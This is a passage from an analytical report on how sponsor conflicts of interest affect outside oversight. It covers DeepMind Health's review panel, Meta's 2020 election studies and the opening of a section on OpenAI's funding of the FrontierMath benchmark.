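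CRAIG is furthest from the AAUP's standard on selection, though it does well on a separate principle that partnerships should publish their criteria and explain how to apply. The forum's laboratory trial would fail the publication rule, which limits delays to 60 days, because its board could delay the results indefinitely. The AAUP wrote that rule with patents in mind, and the limit would be hard to defend for a study that might help someone build a biological weapon. A better rule for such cases would keep the security review but exclude sponsors from it, and would require the board to announce when it withholds results.

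The principles offer the least protection when researchers anticipate what a sponsor wants. If Berkeley's academics had held five of the eight seats on the board, they could have approved any slate they wanted, but BP would still have been the only sponsor. The AAUP recognises that sponsors may threaten to end their funding to steer research. It asks universities to prohibit sudden termination, or at least to insist on three months' notice, during which the sponsor keeps paying salaries and research costs. Three months is long enough for a graduate student to find another supervisor but too short to finish most studies, so a director who wants to protect a five-year project would still have to consider how the sponsor will react.

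## DeepMind Health's independent review panel: annual public scrutiny that the company could end

In 2016 DeepMind, a British AI company that Google had bought two years earlier, gave nine outsiders a budget to investigate its new health unit, DeepMind Health, and let them publish whatever they found. This was much bolder than the satisfaction surveys that outside evaluators run at university research centres. The panel produced two annual reports before the company closed it.

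The panel examined a company's products and conduct rather than a nonprofit's research, so it was not quite a bias review. But it had the same conflict of interest as a sponsored research body, because the company it examined chose its members and paid its expenses. It is also the best-documented case in AI of outsiders reviewing a company every year and reporting publicly.

### Why DeepMind wanted reviewers

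DeepMind Health's first product was Streams, a phone app it built with the Royal Free, a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Streams alerted doctors and nurses when blood tests suggested acute kidney injury. It relied on a standard NHS formula and used no AI. In October and November 2015, the Royal Free sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so that the company could test the app.

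DeepMind launched the health unit and announced the panel in February 2016. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who set it up, wrote in the first report by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) that he wanted angry, critical people because the company needed someone "to yell at us". Huppert, the panel's chair, gave a more practical reason in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, saying DeepMind knew its move into healthcare would attract criticism because many people did not want Google to have even more of their data.

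DeepMind later stressed, in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (Suleyman and King, 2017), that it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". The announcement came only about two months before *New Scientist* criticised the data agreement in April 2016. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, dates the invitations to June, which would put them after the article. Either way, the Royal Free had already handed over the records, so the panel could not have objected beforehand.

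### The panel's members and terms

Suleyman decided which fields he wanted on the panel and then picked the members personally. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, became chair by a vote of the group. The others were:

- Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service
- Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot and patient safety campaigner
- Elisabeth Buggins, who had chaired NHS organisations
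- Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist
- Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*
- Donal O'Donoghue, a kidney specialist
- Matthew Taylor, head of the Royal Society of Arts
- John Tooke, a senior medical academic

The panel's members worked unpaid, as a sign of independence. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to cover the difference. Instead of the usual non-disclosure agreements, the members and the company agreed on a short pledge that left members free to talk to the press whenever they wished. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some convincing.

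The panel set its own agenda, and its only obligation was to publish an annual report. Huppert says members could see any information they asked for except confidential patient data, and that DeepMind had no say in what they wrote. Suleyman wrote his introduction to the first report before reading it, according to *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017).

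These terms gave the panel far more freedom than EUGT's advisory board, which met with car company representatives in the room. But appointments lasted only a year, and Suleyman had chosen all the members himself.

### The audits behind the first report

The panel lacked the expertise to judge software security, so it asked three firms for quotations and hired First Base Technologies. Over two weeks, First Base examined the app, its connections to other systems, the servers, the data centre and the way DeepMind wrote its software. It found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published the results in full. DeepMind argued that the medium-severity weakness posed no material risk but agreed to fix it.

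Huppert asked Microsoft's health business whether it would accept a similar audit. It replied that it didn't need one, because it knew its software was secure.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) questions whether a board should commission audits when the company can order its own, since the board's audits might add little and cost a lot. DeepMind's experience answers this objection fairly well. A company that orders its own audit can choose the auditor and keep the results private, but at DeepMind the panel chose the auditor and controlled whether the results were published. The cost was also modest, since the £59,315 covered the secretariat and the whole year's reviews.

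The panel asked the Royal Colleges, the professional bodies for British doctors, to suggest clinical reviewers for DeepMind's three main projects. The reviewers liked the technology's potential but thought DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it would be to introduce. Hu-Tech, a consultancy that studies how people use equipment, found more mundane faults in the Streams app. For example, clinicians could not operate the screen in surgical gloves, and the app did not make clear who was responsible for responding to an alert.

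### The Royal Free data agreement

The most important question was whether DeepMind had acted lawfully when it took the 1.6 million records. The panel commissioned an opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve and said it did not want a defence of the company. Under UK law, a data controller decides how to use personal data, and a data processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor, which left the Royal Free responsible for the transfer. He found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence, but he thought it had done too little to calm fears that Google would get the data.

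On 3 July 2017, two days before the panel's report came out, the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the law. Its complaints, carried in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), included the hospital's failure to inform patients adequately. The regulator also treated DeepMind as a processor, so its ruling supported Wainman's advice.

The panel then declined to comment further on the transfer. It had no role in reviewing the Royal Free and had not discussed the matter with the hospital. The only concern it listed about the original agreement was a "lack of clarity", which it noted the parties had since corrected. Suleyman and King were more critical of DeepMind in their statement on the ruling, admitting that the company had underestimated the rules on patient data, had been wrong not to publicise the project, and had not done enough to involve patients.

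medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records, accused the reviewers of avoiding everything DeepMind had done wrong. It had filed a complaint about the project itself, and it blamed DeepMind for breaches that the regulator attributed to the hospital. Still, it had a point about the panel's choice of questions. A processor can follow its instructions and still accept far more data than a test needs, and nothing in the panel's terms stopped it from asking whether DeepMind had done so.

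The panel also did not ask DeepMind an obvious question about its motives. At the press briefing, Huppert said he thought DeepMind had originally hoped to apply AI to NHS services and had stepped back when it found the data in poor shape. When Quartz asked whether the panel had discussed this with the company, Burbidge said it had not talked to DeepMind about how its plans for the Royal Free had changed. She had also told reporters that Streams used a "different kind" of AI, and DeepMind had to correct her. None of the nine panel members was a data protection specialist. Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers, generally approved of the findings but said DeepMind should appoint one.

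DeepMind gave unusually wide access, but only to reviewers it had picked, so other outsiders could not fill the gap. Powles and Hodson (2018), two prominent critics of the Royal Free deal, wrote that DeepMind and the hospital had rebuffed their repeated requests to audit who had accessed the data.

### The second report's questions about money and Google

In June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) published 12 principles for health technology companies, including privacy, openness and reasonable profit. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against these principles every year. This would have made it easier to compare one year with the next, but the panel ended before it could make a second comparison.

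The panel's report was most critical of DeepMind's business model. DeepMind had not been charging for the early stages of its work, and the panel wanted to know where its money would eventually come from. Possible sources the panel suggested included profits in other countries and more customers for Google's cloud storage. The panel found no plan to sell patient data or use them for advertising, and the contracts it had seen clearly restricted what DeepMind could do with data. But it warned that people would suspect a hidden motive until DeepMind explained its business model.

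The panel also questioned a promise on DeepMind Health's website that data would never be connected to Google accounts or services. A breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud, which some people might see as a breach of that promise. The panel thought Google's cloud was secure, but it wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant.

The panel asked whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could drop the ethical commitments that went beyond the law. It urged DeepMind to find ways of "entrenching its separation" from Alphabet so that its promises would last.

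In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018), the company replied that it was still developing its business model and would share its ideas later. It promised more clarity about its hospital contracts but did not commit to entrenching the separation.

The panel came closest to a bias review when it considered which problems DeepMind chose to work on. In 2017 it could not tell how the company chose among the many requests it received from clinicians. A year later it was satisfied that DeepMind was tackling important problems rather than easy or commercially attractive ones, and it gave breast screening as a good example. That project did address a serious shortage of radiologists, but one good choice is weak evidence about the others, and the panel published no list of requests that DeepMind had declined.

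### What DeepMind changed

DeepMind answered the first report point by point in DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), and the panel followed up on most of those points a year later.

| The panel's request | DeepMind's response |
|---|---|
| Fix the security weaknesses | The panel accepted in 2018 that DeepMind had dealt with them |
| Publish all contracts with public bodies | Agreed; it published its agreements with hospital trusts in Taunton and Yeovil |
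| Involve patients and the public | Created a group of more than 50 patients and carers and held public events |
| Make Streams safer and easier to use | Added a warning for lost signal and replaced an ambiguous response button; the problem with gloves remained |
| Consider how hospitals might use Streams data to judge staff or in lawsuits | Said it had not designed Streams to manage staff performance, and that hospitals could have its activity logs for legal cases |
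| Explain the business model | Still undecided in June 2018 |
| Entrench the separation from Alphabet | No commitment |

The panel said public engagement had changed most radically, but found that DeepMind still communicated poorly about its relationship with Google. Some changes began before the panel published anything. DeepMind Health said it had already met many of the Royal Colleges in response to the reviewers' earlier comments.

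Most of the changes DeepMind made also improved its product or helped win over hospitals, but it did not make the one that would have limited its owner's freedom. This pattern is consistent with the difference between mild and severe conflicts of interest.

### New terms for the reviewers

After the first year, the panel asked DeepMind to pay its members, because some could not afford to give so much unpaid time. They agreed on £6,157 a year each, the rate for a non-executive director in the NHS. For nine members, that came to about £55,400 a year, more than the panel's entire original budget. The fee was too small to influence the judgment of people of this standing, and without it only those who could work for nothing could have served.

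Other changes favoured the company. The panel had asked for staggered three-year terms, and DeepMind had said in 2017 that it agreed. In the 2018 report, however, appointments were for one year, "with a suggested appointment of up to 3 years". The panel's chair and a company representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI would make the final decision. Commenting on the first report for the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society had praised the panel's terms but suggested open applications for membership.

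DeepMind also asked for at least five working days' notice before the reviewers published anything about their work outside the annual report, so that it could respond, and the panel agreed. This restricted the reviewers' original freedom to speak at any time, although many journalists give companies a similar chance to comment. The members had no contract they could have used to resist the change.

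### The move to Google

On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) presented the move as a way to bring the app to hospitals around the world. They promised that hospitals would keep control of patient data but did not mention the panel.

The news that the panel was ending came out through the press. A Financial Times report, reposted by the trade association BIIA, quoted a company spokesperson who said the panel had been a governance structure for a UK entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort. A global effort may be a reason to add members from other countries, but it does not explain why the company ended outside review altogether. A year earlier, the panel had thanked DeepMind for assurances that its funding would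 be "an ongoing commitment".

Julia Powles told the newspaper that the transfer broke public promises never to connect people's health data with Google, and that such promises were meaningless without a contract. Huppert, who had stepped down as chair that summer under the panel's term limit, was confident that Google would handle the data properly because the hospitals still controlled them. The contracts did restrict the use of data, as Huppert said, but no contract protected the separation from Google, which was Powles's concern, or the review panel.

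Press reports also described disagreements between the panel and the company over access to information, the force of its recommendations and its independence from Google. Huppert's account describes a serious limit on access, though not a quarrel. Members had signed no confidentiality agreements, so they could not learn about Alphabet plans that were shared only under such agreements. This left them free to tell the public everything they knew, but it kept some of the most important information from them, possibly including plans for the reorganisation that ended their work.

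Huppert called the results "a mixed bag". He credited the panel with several improvements at DeepMind Health, some of which outlasted the panel, but conceded that it had failed to show that the company was trustworthy. He partly blamed journalists, who were so used to sanitised corporate reports that they took the panel's mild criticisms as hints of something worse. He also thought the panel had too little time and too low a profile, and he asked why the public should have trusted its members to act on their behalf. As its former chair, he had reason to judge the panel generously, so his admissions are more persuasive than his praise. He wrote that neither of the groups that took over DeepMind Health's work had used an equivalent panel.

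### What a lasting panel would have needed

The panel could make recommendations, but DeepMind did not have to follow them. Giving the panel binding power over everything would have been a bad idea, because it would have let nine part-time outsiders run a medical software business with more than 100 staff. A narrower power could have worked, such as an agreement that DeepMind could not weaken its published promises about Google without the panel's consent. Alphabet would have had to sign that agreement too, because DeepMind could not bind its owner.

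Three-year appointments would have made it harder for DeepMind to drop an awkward member, but the company could still have ended the panel. Money held by an outside trustee would have been better protection. At the first year's rate of spending, three years of reviews would have cost about £180,000, or roughly £345,000 with the fees that DeepMind later agreed to pay. Reviewers could have accepted confidentiality for a fixed period in exchange for access to Alphabet's plans, provided they could say publicly when the company had refused to tell them something.

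Unlike the panel, the hospitals had protection during the transfer to Google, which was not complete until September 2019. DeepMind said it had spent the time getting its partners' full consent and letting them choose whether to continue. It named three hospital trusts that would keep working with it on Streams. Yeovil, which had also signed a contract for the app, was not among them. If those contracts had required whoever ran Streams to pay for an independent panel, Google would have inherited that obligation along with the app.

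The data protection regulator's powers came from law, so it did not need a contract. When the move was announced, the regulator said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. WiredGov's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) shows that the regulator was still reporting on the Royal Free's compliance months after DeepMind said it would disband the panel.

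## Meta and the 2020 US election studies: free publication without control of the data

DeepMind's reviewers could publish freely, but they depended on the company for information about its plans. Academics who worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, faced the same problem on a much larger scale. In 2020 Meta agreed to let them run experiments on its users during the US presidential election and publish the results without needing its permission. The academics found few effects on political attitudes. Critics have since questioned how much those findings depended on things only Meta knew or controlled.

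### The terms of the partnership

Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. The founders of Social Science One, an earlier programme for sharing Facebook data, recommended them to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then recruited colleagues from the programme's members. In all, 17 outside academics worked with dozens of Meta employees.

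Formally, an academic lead author had the final say over each study's analysis and text, and Meta could not block any result. Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The researchers registered their plans before they had any data.

Meta covered the costs of the studies but paid nothing to the academics or their universities. However, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) disclose in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* that nine of the academic authors, including Stroud and Tucker, had other past or present ties to Meta, such as grants, fees, consulting work or shares.

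Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent rapporteur, an observer who reports publicly on how the work was done. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings, interviewed 41 people, and read emails, drafts and journal reviews. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said the academics also refused to meet Meta's public relations staff. He said that when Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected and Meta waited.

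The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In three experiments, the researchers showed some users posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts, or reduced posts from like-minded sources. These changes greatly altered what people saw but had little effect on their political attitudes.

### What Meta kept

Some of the academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation or helped people believe true things, but Meta refused. It may have thought this impractical, which would have been a permitted reason, but only Meta could judge what its engineers could do. The academics could therefore study the effects of removing a feature from Facebook, but not whether a better design would have helped.

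The outside academics also never held the raw data on individual users. Academics who work with social media companies often get access to such data by becoming temporary employees. This team declined to do so because it wanted no financial connection with Meta. That decision made the team more dependent on Meta's staff. Its members could check the code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it, but they could not explore the data on their own computers.

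Meta's employees also knew far more about its systems than the academics did. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but would probably not volunteer anything more. One episode he saw fitted this description. The academics on one paper asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all, since another team on the project was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. He saw no such reticence about methods. Meta's researchers offered plenty of advice on them, and the academics made the final decisions.

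Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments on users' feeds to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. The academics agreed. Wagner said in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* that the recommendation could be read as an attempt to make the first big headlines reassuring and so weaken the case for regulation. It also had an innocent explanation, because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal.

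Meta could cite the early papers in its defence. Clegg's statement said they added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to this interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal, pointing out that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause.

The other papers have taken years. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on 36,906 users, appeared in March, and *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) appeared in July. The right to publish did not ensure that the findings came out while legislators were still discussing that election.

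### Wagner's verdict and the academics' reply

Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner judged the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but he called this "independence by permission". Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quoted him as writing that such independence "is not independent at all".

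He thought independent researchers would need some outside funding, the raw data, knowledge of the platform's inner workings, and control over which work comes first. The project lacked outside funding and the raw data, and had only part of the other two. He also doubted that other countries could copy it, since many academics cannot afford to work for years without pay and find their own money for assistants and publicity.

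As far as Wagner could see, Meta kept most of its promises, but the academics had no way to continue if the company changed its mind. His argument therefore does not depend on Meta having behaved badly. Meta had no comparable partnership for the 2024 election, according to Jackson (2024) in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*.

The academics have defended the project's value and their control over it. Tucker told Times Higher Education that the findings were a "huge illustration" of why platforms should give outsiders data. Andrew Guess of Princeton, who led two of the first papers, said in a statement from the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023) that the academics had helped decide which questions to ask, what data to collect and how to design the experiments.

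A later article accused the project of giving Meta control over how researchers coded their variables. Two other members of the team, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), strongly rejected that description in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, though they agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifiers and categories makes findings hard to replicate.

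The academics decided how to use Meta's categories but could not fully check how Meta had assigned them. In the feed experiment, for instance, content counted as untrustworthy if it came from an account with two or more reports against it. An outsider cannot repeat that classification without Meta's records.

### The 63 emergency measures

The dispute over Meta's emergency measures concerns an experiment that Guess led on Facebook's news feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Randomly chosen users saw posts in chronological order, while a comparison group kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

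But Meta changed the algorithm during the experiment. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of viral and inflammatory content. Jackson, who helped to write a leaked congressional memo about them, describes several:

- Facebook showed a post to fewer people if its software suspected hate speech or incitement. The reduction matched the software's confidence, so a post it judged 40% likely to break the rules lost 40% of its distribution.
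- It did something similar to posts whose wording matched claims of voter fraud. It ended this on 30 November, restored it after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and ended it again at the end of that month.
- It demoted news publishers with low scores for quality, and users who repeatedly posted claims that fact-checkers had rated false.
- It stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old, because many of the groups that spread false claims about the election were new.

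*The Wall Street Journal* reported on the measures in October 2020, before the election. Meta later gave a full list, with dates, to the congressional committee investigating the Capitol attack, but the leaked memo described only 12 of the 63, and the rest were still secret in October 2024. The 2023 paper did not mention the measures, although it warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

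In September 2024, *Science* published *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a critical letter by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024). They used another dataset from Meta to compare views of news from more than a thousand trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets, and found that the untrustworthy share of views fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021. They argued that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of the difference Guess's team reported.

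As a rough calculation, suppose 100 of every 1,000 posts in the time-ordered feed were untrustworthy. The algorithm's feed, with 40.9% fewer, would have had about 59. If the measures had cut the algorithm's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, that figure would have been about 78 without them, and the gap between the feeds would shrink from 41% to 22%. If the measures applied only from election day, for a little over half of the experiment, the gap would be about 32%. On either assumption, the algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the time-ordered feed, even without the measures.

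The two sets of figures measure slightly different things, so this is only an illustration. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess's team looked at reports against accounts. They also noted that the two periods did not fully overlap and that a surge of election falsehoods could have affected their estimate.

The measures did not spoil the randomisation. Both groups used Facebook during the same weeks, so the comparison was fair for those weeks. But the study compared a time-ordered feed with an emergency version of the algorithm, so its results are a poor guide to the algorithm people use in an ordinary month.

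*Science* published the letter with an editorial, "Context matters in social media". The journal's editor, Holden Thorp, wanted to attach a more prominent caution to the original paper than a letter alone would provide, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The paper's authors stood by their methods and results, and said they had presented their findings more cautiously than Meta had.

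Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to air filters that a factory installs only while somebody measures its pollution. The comparison describes the possible effect on the result well, but it also hints at a motive that nobody has shown. Meta had an obvious reason to restrain false claims and incitement around a disputed election, whether or not academics were studying its users.

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the project, reported that misinformation spread more slowly than other political content, partly because of periods of aggressive moderation. Its publication also counts against any suggestion that Meta censored the subject, but the paper appeared 17 months after the first papers had made headlines.

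Preregistration did not help because it bound only the researchers. They had to declare their plans in advance and report any departures, and one of the studies disclosed three dozen departures. Meta had no equivalent duty to record changes to the product under study. A better agreement would have required Meta to give the academics a dated log of every change that could affect the results, with permission to publish it alongside the paper. Months-long outside tests of AI models would need the same protection.

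### The estimated effect on votes for Trump

The second dispute concerns an experiment in which Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate their Facebook or Instagram accounts before the election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate for six weeks and the rest $25 to deactivate for one week.

Participants scored 1 if they said they had voted for Donald Trump, −1 if they had voted for Joe Biden and 0 otherwise. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026. That would happen if 13 in every 1,000 participants switched from Trump to Biden, or if 26 in every 1,000 did not vote instead of voting for Trump. (Critics have called this a 2.6% reduction in Trump's votes, which is a little loose, because the average covers all participants and not just his voters.)

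The result had a p-value of 0.015. If leaving Facebook had no effect on votes, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 1.5% of such experiments. The result would count as statistically significant by the usual 5% standard.

The researchers tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, 16 in total. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one result would be significant at the 5% level. The researchers had therefore promised to use q-values, which correct for the number of tests. A result's q-value estimates the share of false alarms among all the results called significant when the cutoff is just loose enough to include that result.

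The simplest method ranks the results from strongest to weakest, then multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. The vote result came third, behind falls in political participation on both platforms, so its corrected value would be 0.015 × 16 ÷ 3, or 0.08. The researchers used a slightly refined method that gave 0.076, and they reported that the effect did not meet their threshold of 0.05. Leaving out Instagram would not have changed this, since the simple method gives 0.06 for Facebook's eight outcomes alone.

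The correction is easy to defend. The team registered the rule on 22 September 2020, before it had any results, and applied it to every outcome. It also put the vote estimate in the paper's summary and wrote that an effect of that size could matter in a close election. There was also some reason to suspect that the estimate was a fluke. People who left Facebook hardly changed their opinion of Trump, and that small change would predict an effect on votes of about 0.008, less than a third of the estimate.

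But the rule had consequences that suited Meta. Leaving Facebook also appeared to make people slightly less hostile to the other party (p = 0.049, q = 0.189) and slightly better at recognising misinformation (p = 0.012, q = 0.132), but neither result survived the correction. The clearest results were that people who left took part in politics less, mainly online, and knew less about recent news, both of which reflect well on Facebook. These results survived because the evidence for them was stronger, not because the rule favoured them. Still, a reader who treats "not significant" as "no effect" will think better of Facebook than the estimates justify.

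According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta's researchers used looser thresholds in other work, accepting p-values below 0.1 in a study of benefits to users' well-being and below 0.05 in studies suggesting that Facebook increased voter turnout. The 2020 vote result would have met either threshold. If a company's studies use looser rules for benefits than for harms, its published record will favour its product even if every study follows its own rules.

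That comparison is not entirely fair to the election team, which did not choose the rules for Meta's earlier work. A study with only one main outcome also needs no correction for multiple testing. An annual bias review could cheaply check for a double standard by counting the outcomes in each study and recalculating the results under a single rule.

Statistical thresholds are one example of what Bak-Coleman and colleagues call design bias, in which choices about how to run a study make a convenient result more likely. The length of the experiment is another example, because if social media makes people more hostile over many years, a break of a few weeks may not reverse the damage. An experiment on individuals also cannot show what would happen if everyone left Facebook, because those who leave still live among people who use it.

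Allcott and colleagues acknowledged both limits. The timing may also have mattered. An earlier experiment that Allcott and Gentzkow also ran found that leaving Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reduced polarisation on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. The 2020 experiment ruled out effects larger than 0.04. The two studies covered different issues, but Wagner also thought researchers were least likely to see polarisation fall during a presidential campaign, because people meet political arguments everywhere.

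### Meta's other data programmes

Social Science One had already shown how dependent researchers were on Meta's data. The programme promised academics data on links shared on Facebook, but they waited almost two years for it. The data turned out to omit users whose political leanings Facebook could not detect, almost half of its US users. By the time Meta acknowledged the error, at least 110 researchers had received the faulty data, according to *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science*.

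Nothing suggests that Meta did this deliberately. But nobody outside the company could compare the data with another source, so researchers had published several papers before the error emerged. Meta's critics also depend on the company for data. Bagchi and colleagues used Meta's dataset of shared links for their letter, and they reported in 2024 that the company had not updated it since 2022.

In a newer project, Meta is sharing data about teenagers with four research groups through the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research. The project uses registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and commits to publishing the study whatever the results. Like the Health Effects Institute's duty to publish, this commitment protects against suppression better than an ordinary right to publish.

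However, the researchers are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw, shared or responded to. This restriction has a serious privacy justification, since the users are children, but it also prevents the researchers from studying some of the most likely causes of harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an internal Meta study in which material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. The outside groups could find that time on Instagram has little average effect on well-being without learning anything about the effect of that material. A company could also look at its data privately before deciding which questions to open to outsiders, and the journal's promise to publish would not reveal this.

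Some researchers are now trying to avoid depending on the companies. In 2025 Tucker and a colleague wrote a commentary on an experiment that reordered people's feeds without a platform's help, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Showing people fewer or more posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents changed how they felt about the other party. These results do not conflict with the Meta project's, because the experiment tested a different change. But it was close to the kind of new design that Meta had not let the academics try.

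### Undisclosed ties in social media research

The election papers at least disclosed Meta's role and the academics' other ties to the company, which many papers in the field do not do. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received funding from them, or written papers with their employees, and checked the funding and employment ties by hand.

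A tie counted as disclosable if it fell within the period for which a journal asks authors to report competing interests, which ranges from three years at *Nature* to five at *Science*. 49% of the papers had at least one author with a disclosable tie. Only 20% mentioned any link to industry, whether in a competing-interest statement, an acknowledgement or an author's affiliation, so more than half of the papers with ties mentioned none. Of the 227 papers that expressly declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

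Editors and reviewers also had industry ties. About a third of the papers handled by academic editors had an editor with a recent tie, and none of the published papers disclosed it. About 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals had published had a recent tie. The researchers assumed that anonymous reviewers were similar and estimated that only one paper in five was free of industry ties from writing through to review. That is their least certain figure, because reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical.

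The figure for papers also sounds more alarming than the one for authors because one author with a tie is enough to count the whole paper. Only 21% of authors had a tie, but if they were spread at random, about half of all three-author papers would include at least one of them. The definition of a tie was broad, too. The most common tie was having written a paper with a company employee, and a Microsoft grant counted even if the paper was about Facebook. Journals should usually ask authors to disclose such ties, but they are much weaker evidence of influence than a salary or a contract to test the sponsor's product.

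Company support was also concentrated, with the top tenth of authors accounting for 79% of it, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had ties to the companies, so an editor looking for an experienced reviewer without them would have few people to ask.

The study found some evidence of bias in subject matter. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This is consistent with industrial selection, in which companies support researchers whose interests already suit them, but companies may also have influenced what researchers chose to study. The study did not test whether papers with industry ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies, so it did not measure a funding effect.

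The count is probably too low because it relied on public records. When the researchers compared editors' CVs with those records, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in both. Others can't easily check the count because the researchers withheld their data and main code to avoid identifying individuals. They had also published their criticism of industry influence before doing the study. They disclosed some modest industry ties, including West's role in a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, from which he received no money.

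Some disclosures are now being added after publication. In September 2026, *PNAS Nexus* corrected a 15-month-old paper on conspiracy beliefs to disclose that its editor had received research funding from Google and Meta and had written papers with one of the paper's authors (*Correction to*, 2026).

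## OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark: a contract that delayed disclosure of the funder

Journals asked social media researchers to declare their industry ties, and many did not. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures progress in AI, had instead agreed not to name OpenAI as the funder of FrontierMath, its main mathematics test, until OpenAI gave permission.

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to compare AI models. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced it on 8 November 2024 in *FrontierMath*. It had hundreds of original problems, developed with more than 60 mathematicians. A specialist would typically need hours or days to solve one, and none of the six leading models that Epoch tried could solve more than 2% of the problems. A computer program checks each answer, which is usually too large or complicated for a model to guess.

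FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but the conflict of interest is the same because OpenAI paid for a test of its own models and gains commercially from good scores. For example, OpenAI promoted a model in *GPT-5.2 for science and math* by citing its FrontierMath score of 40.3%.

### Why the problems are secret

A model trained on a problem and its solution may repeat the answer without being able to work it out. Epoch therefore published only a few sample problems, had contributors sign non-disclosure agreements, and told them not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors.

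A company can also benefit from the problems without training on them, by using them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it has 20 versions, each with a 10% chance of solving each of 180 problems. The highest score will be about 14% on average, so reporting only that score will overstate the model's ability by about four percentage points. Engineers could also learn from frequent testing which design changes work. The resulting improvement would be real, but rivals who saw only an occasional final score would not have the same help.

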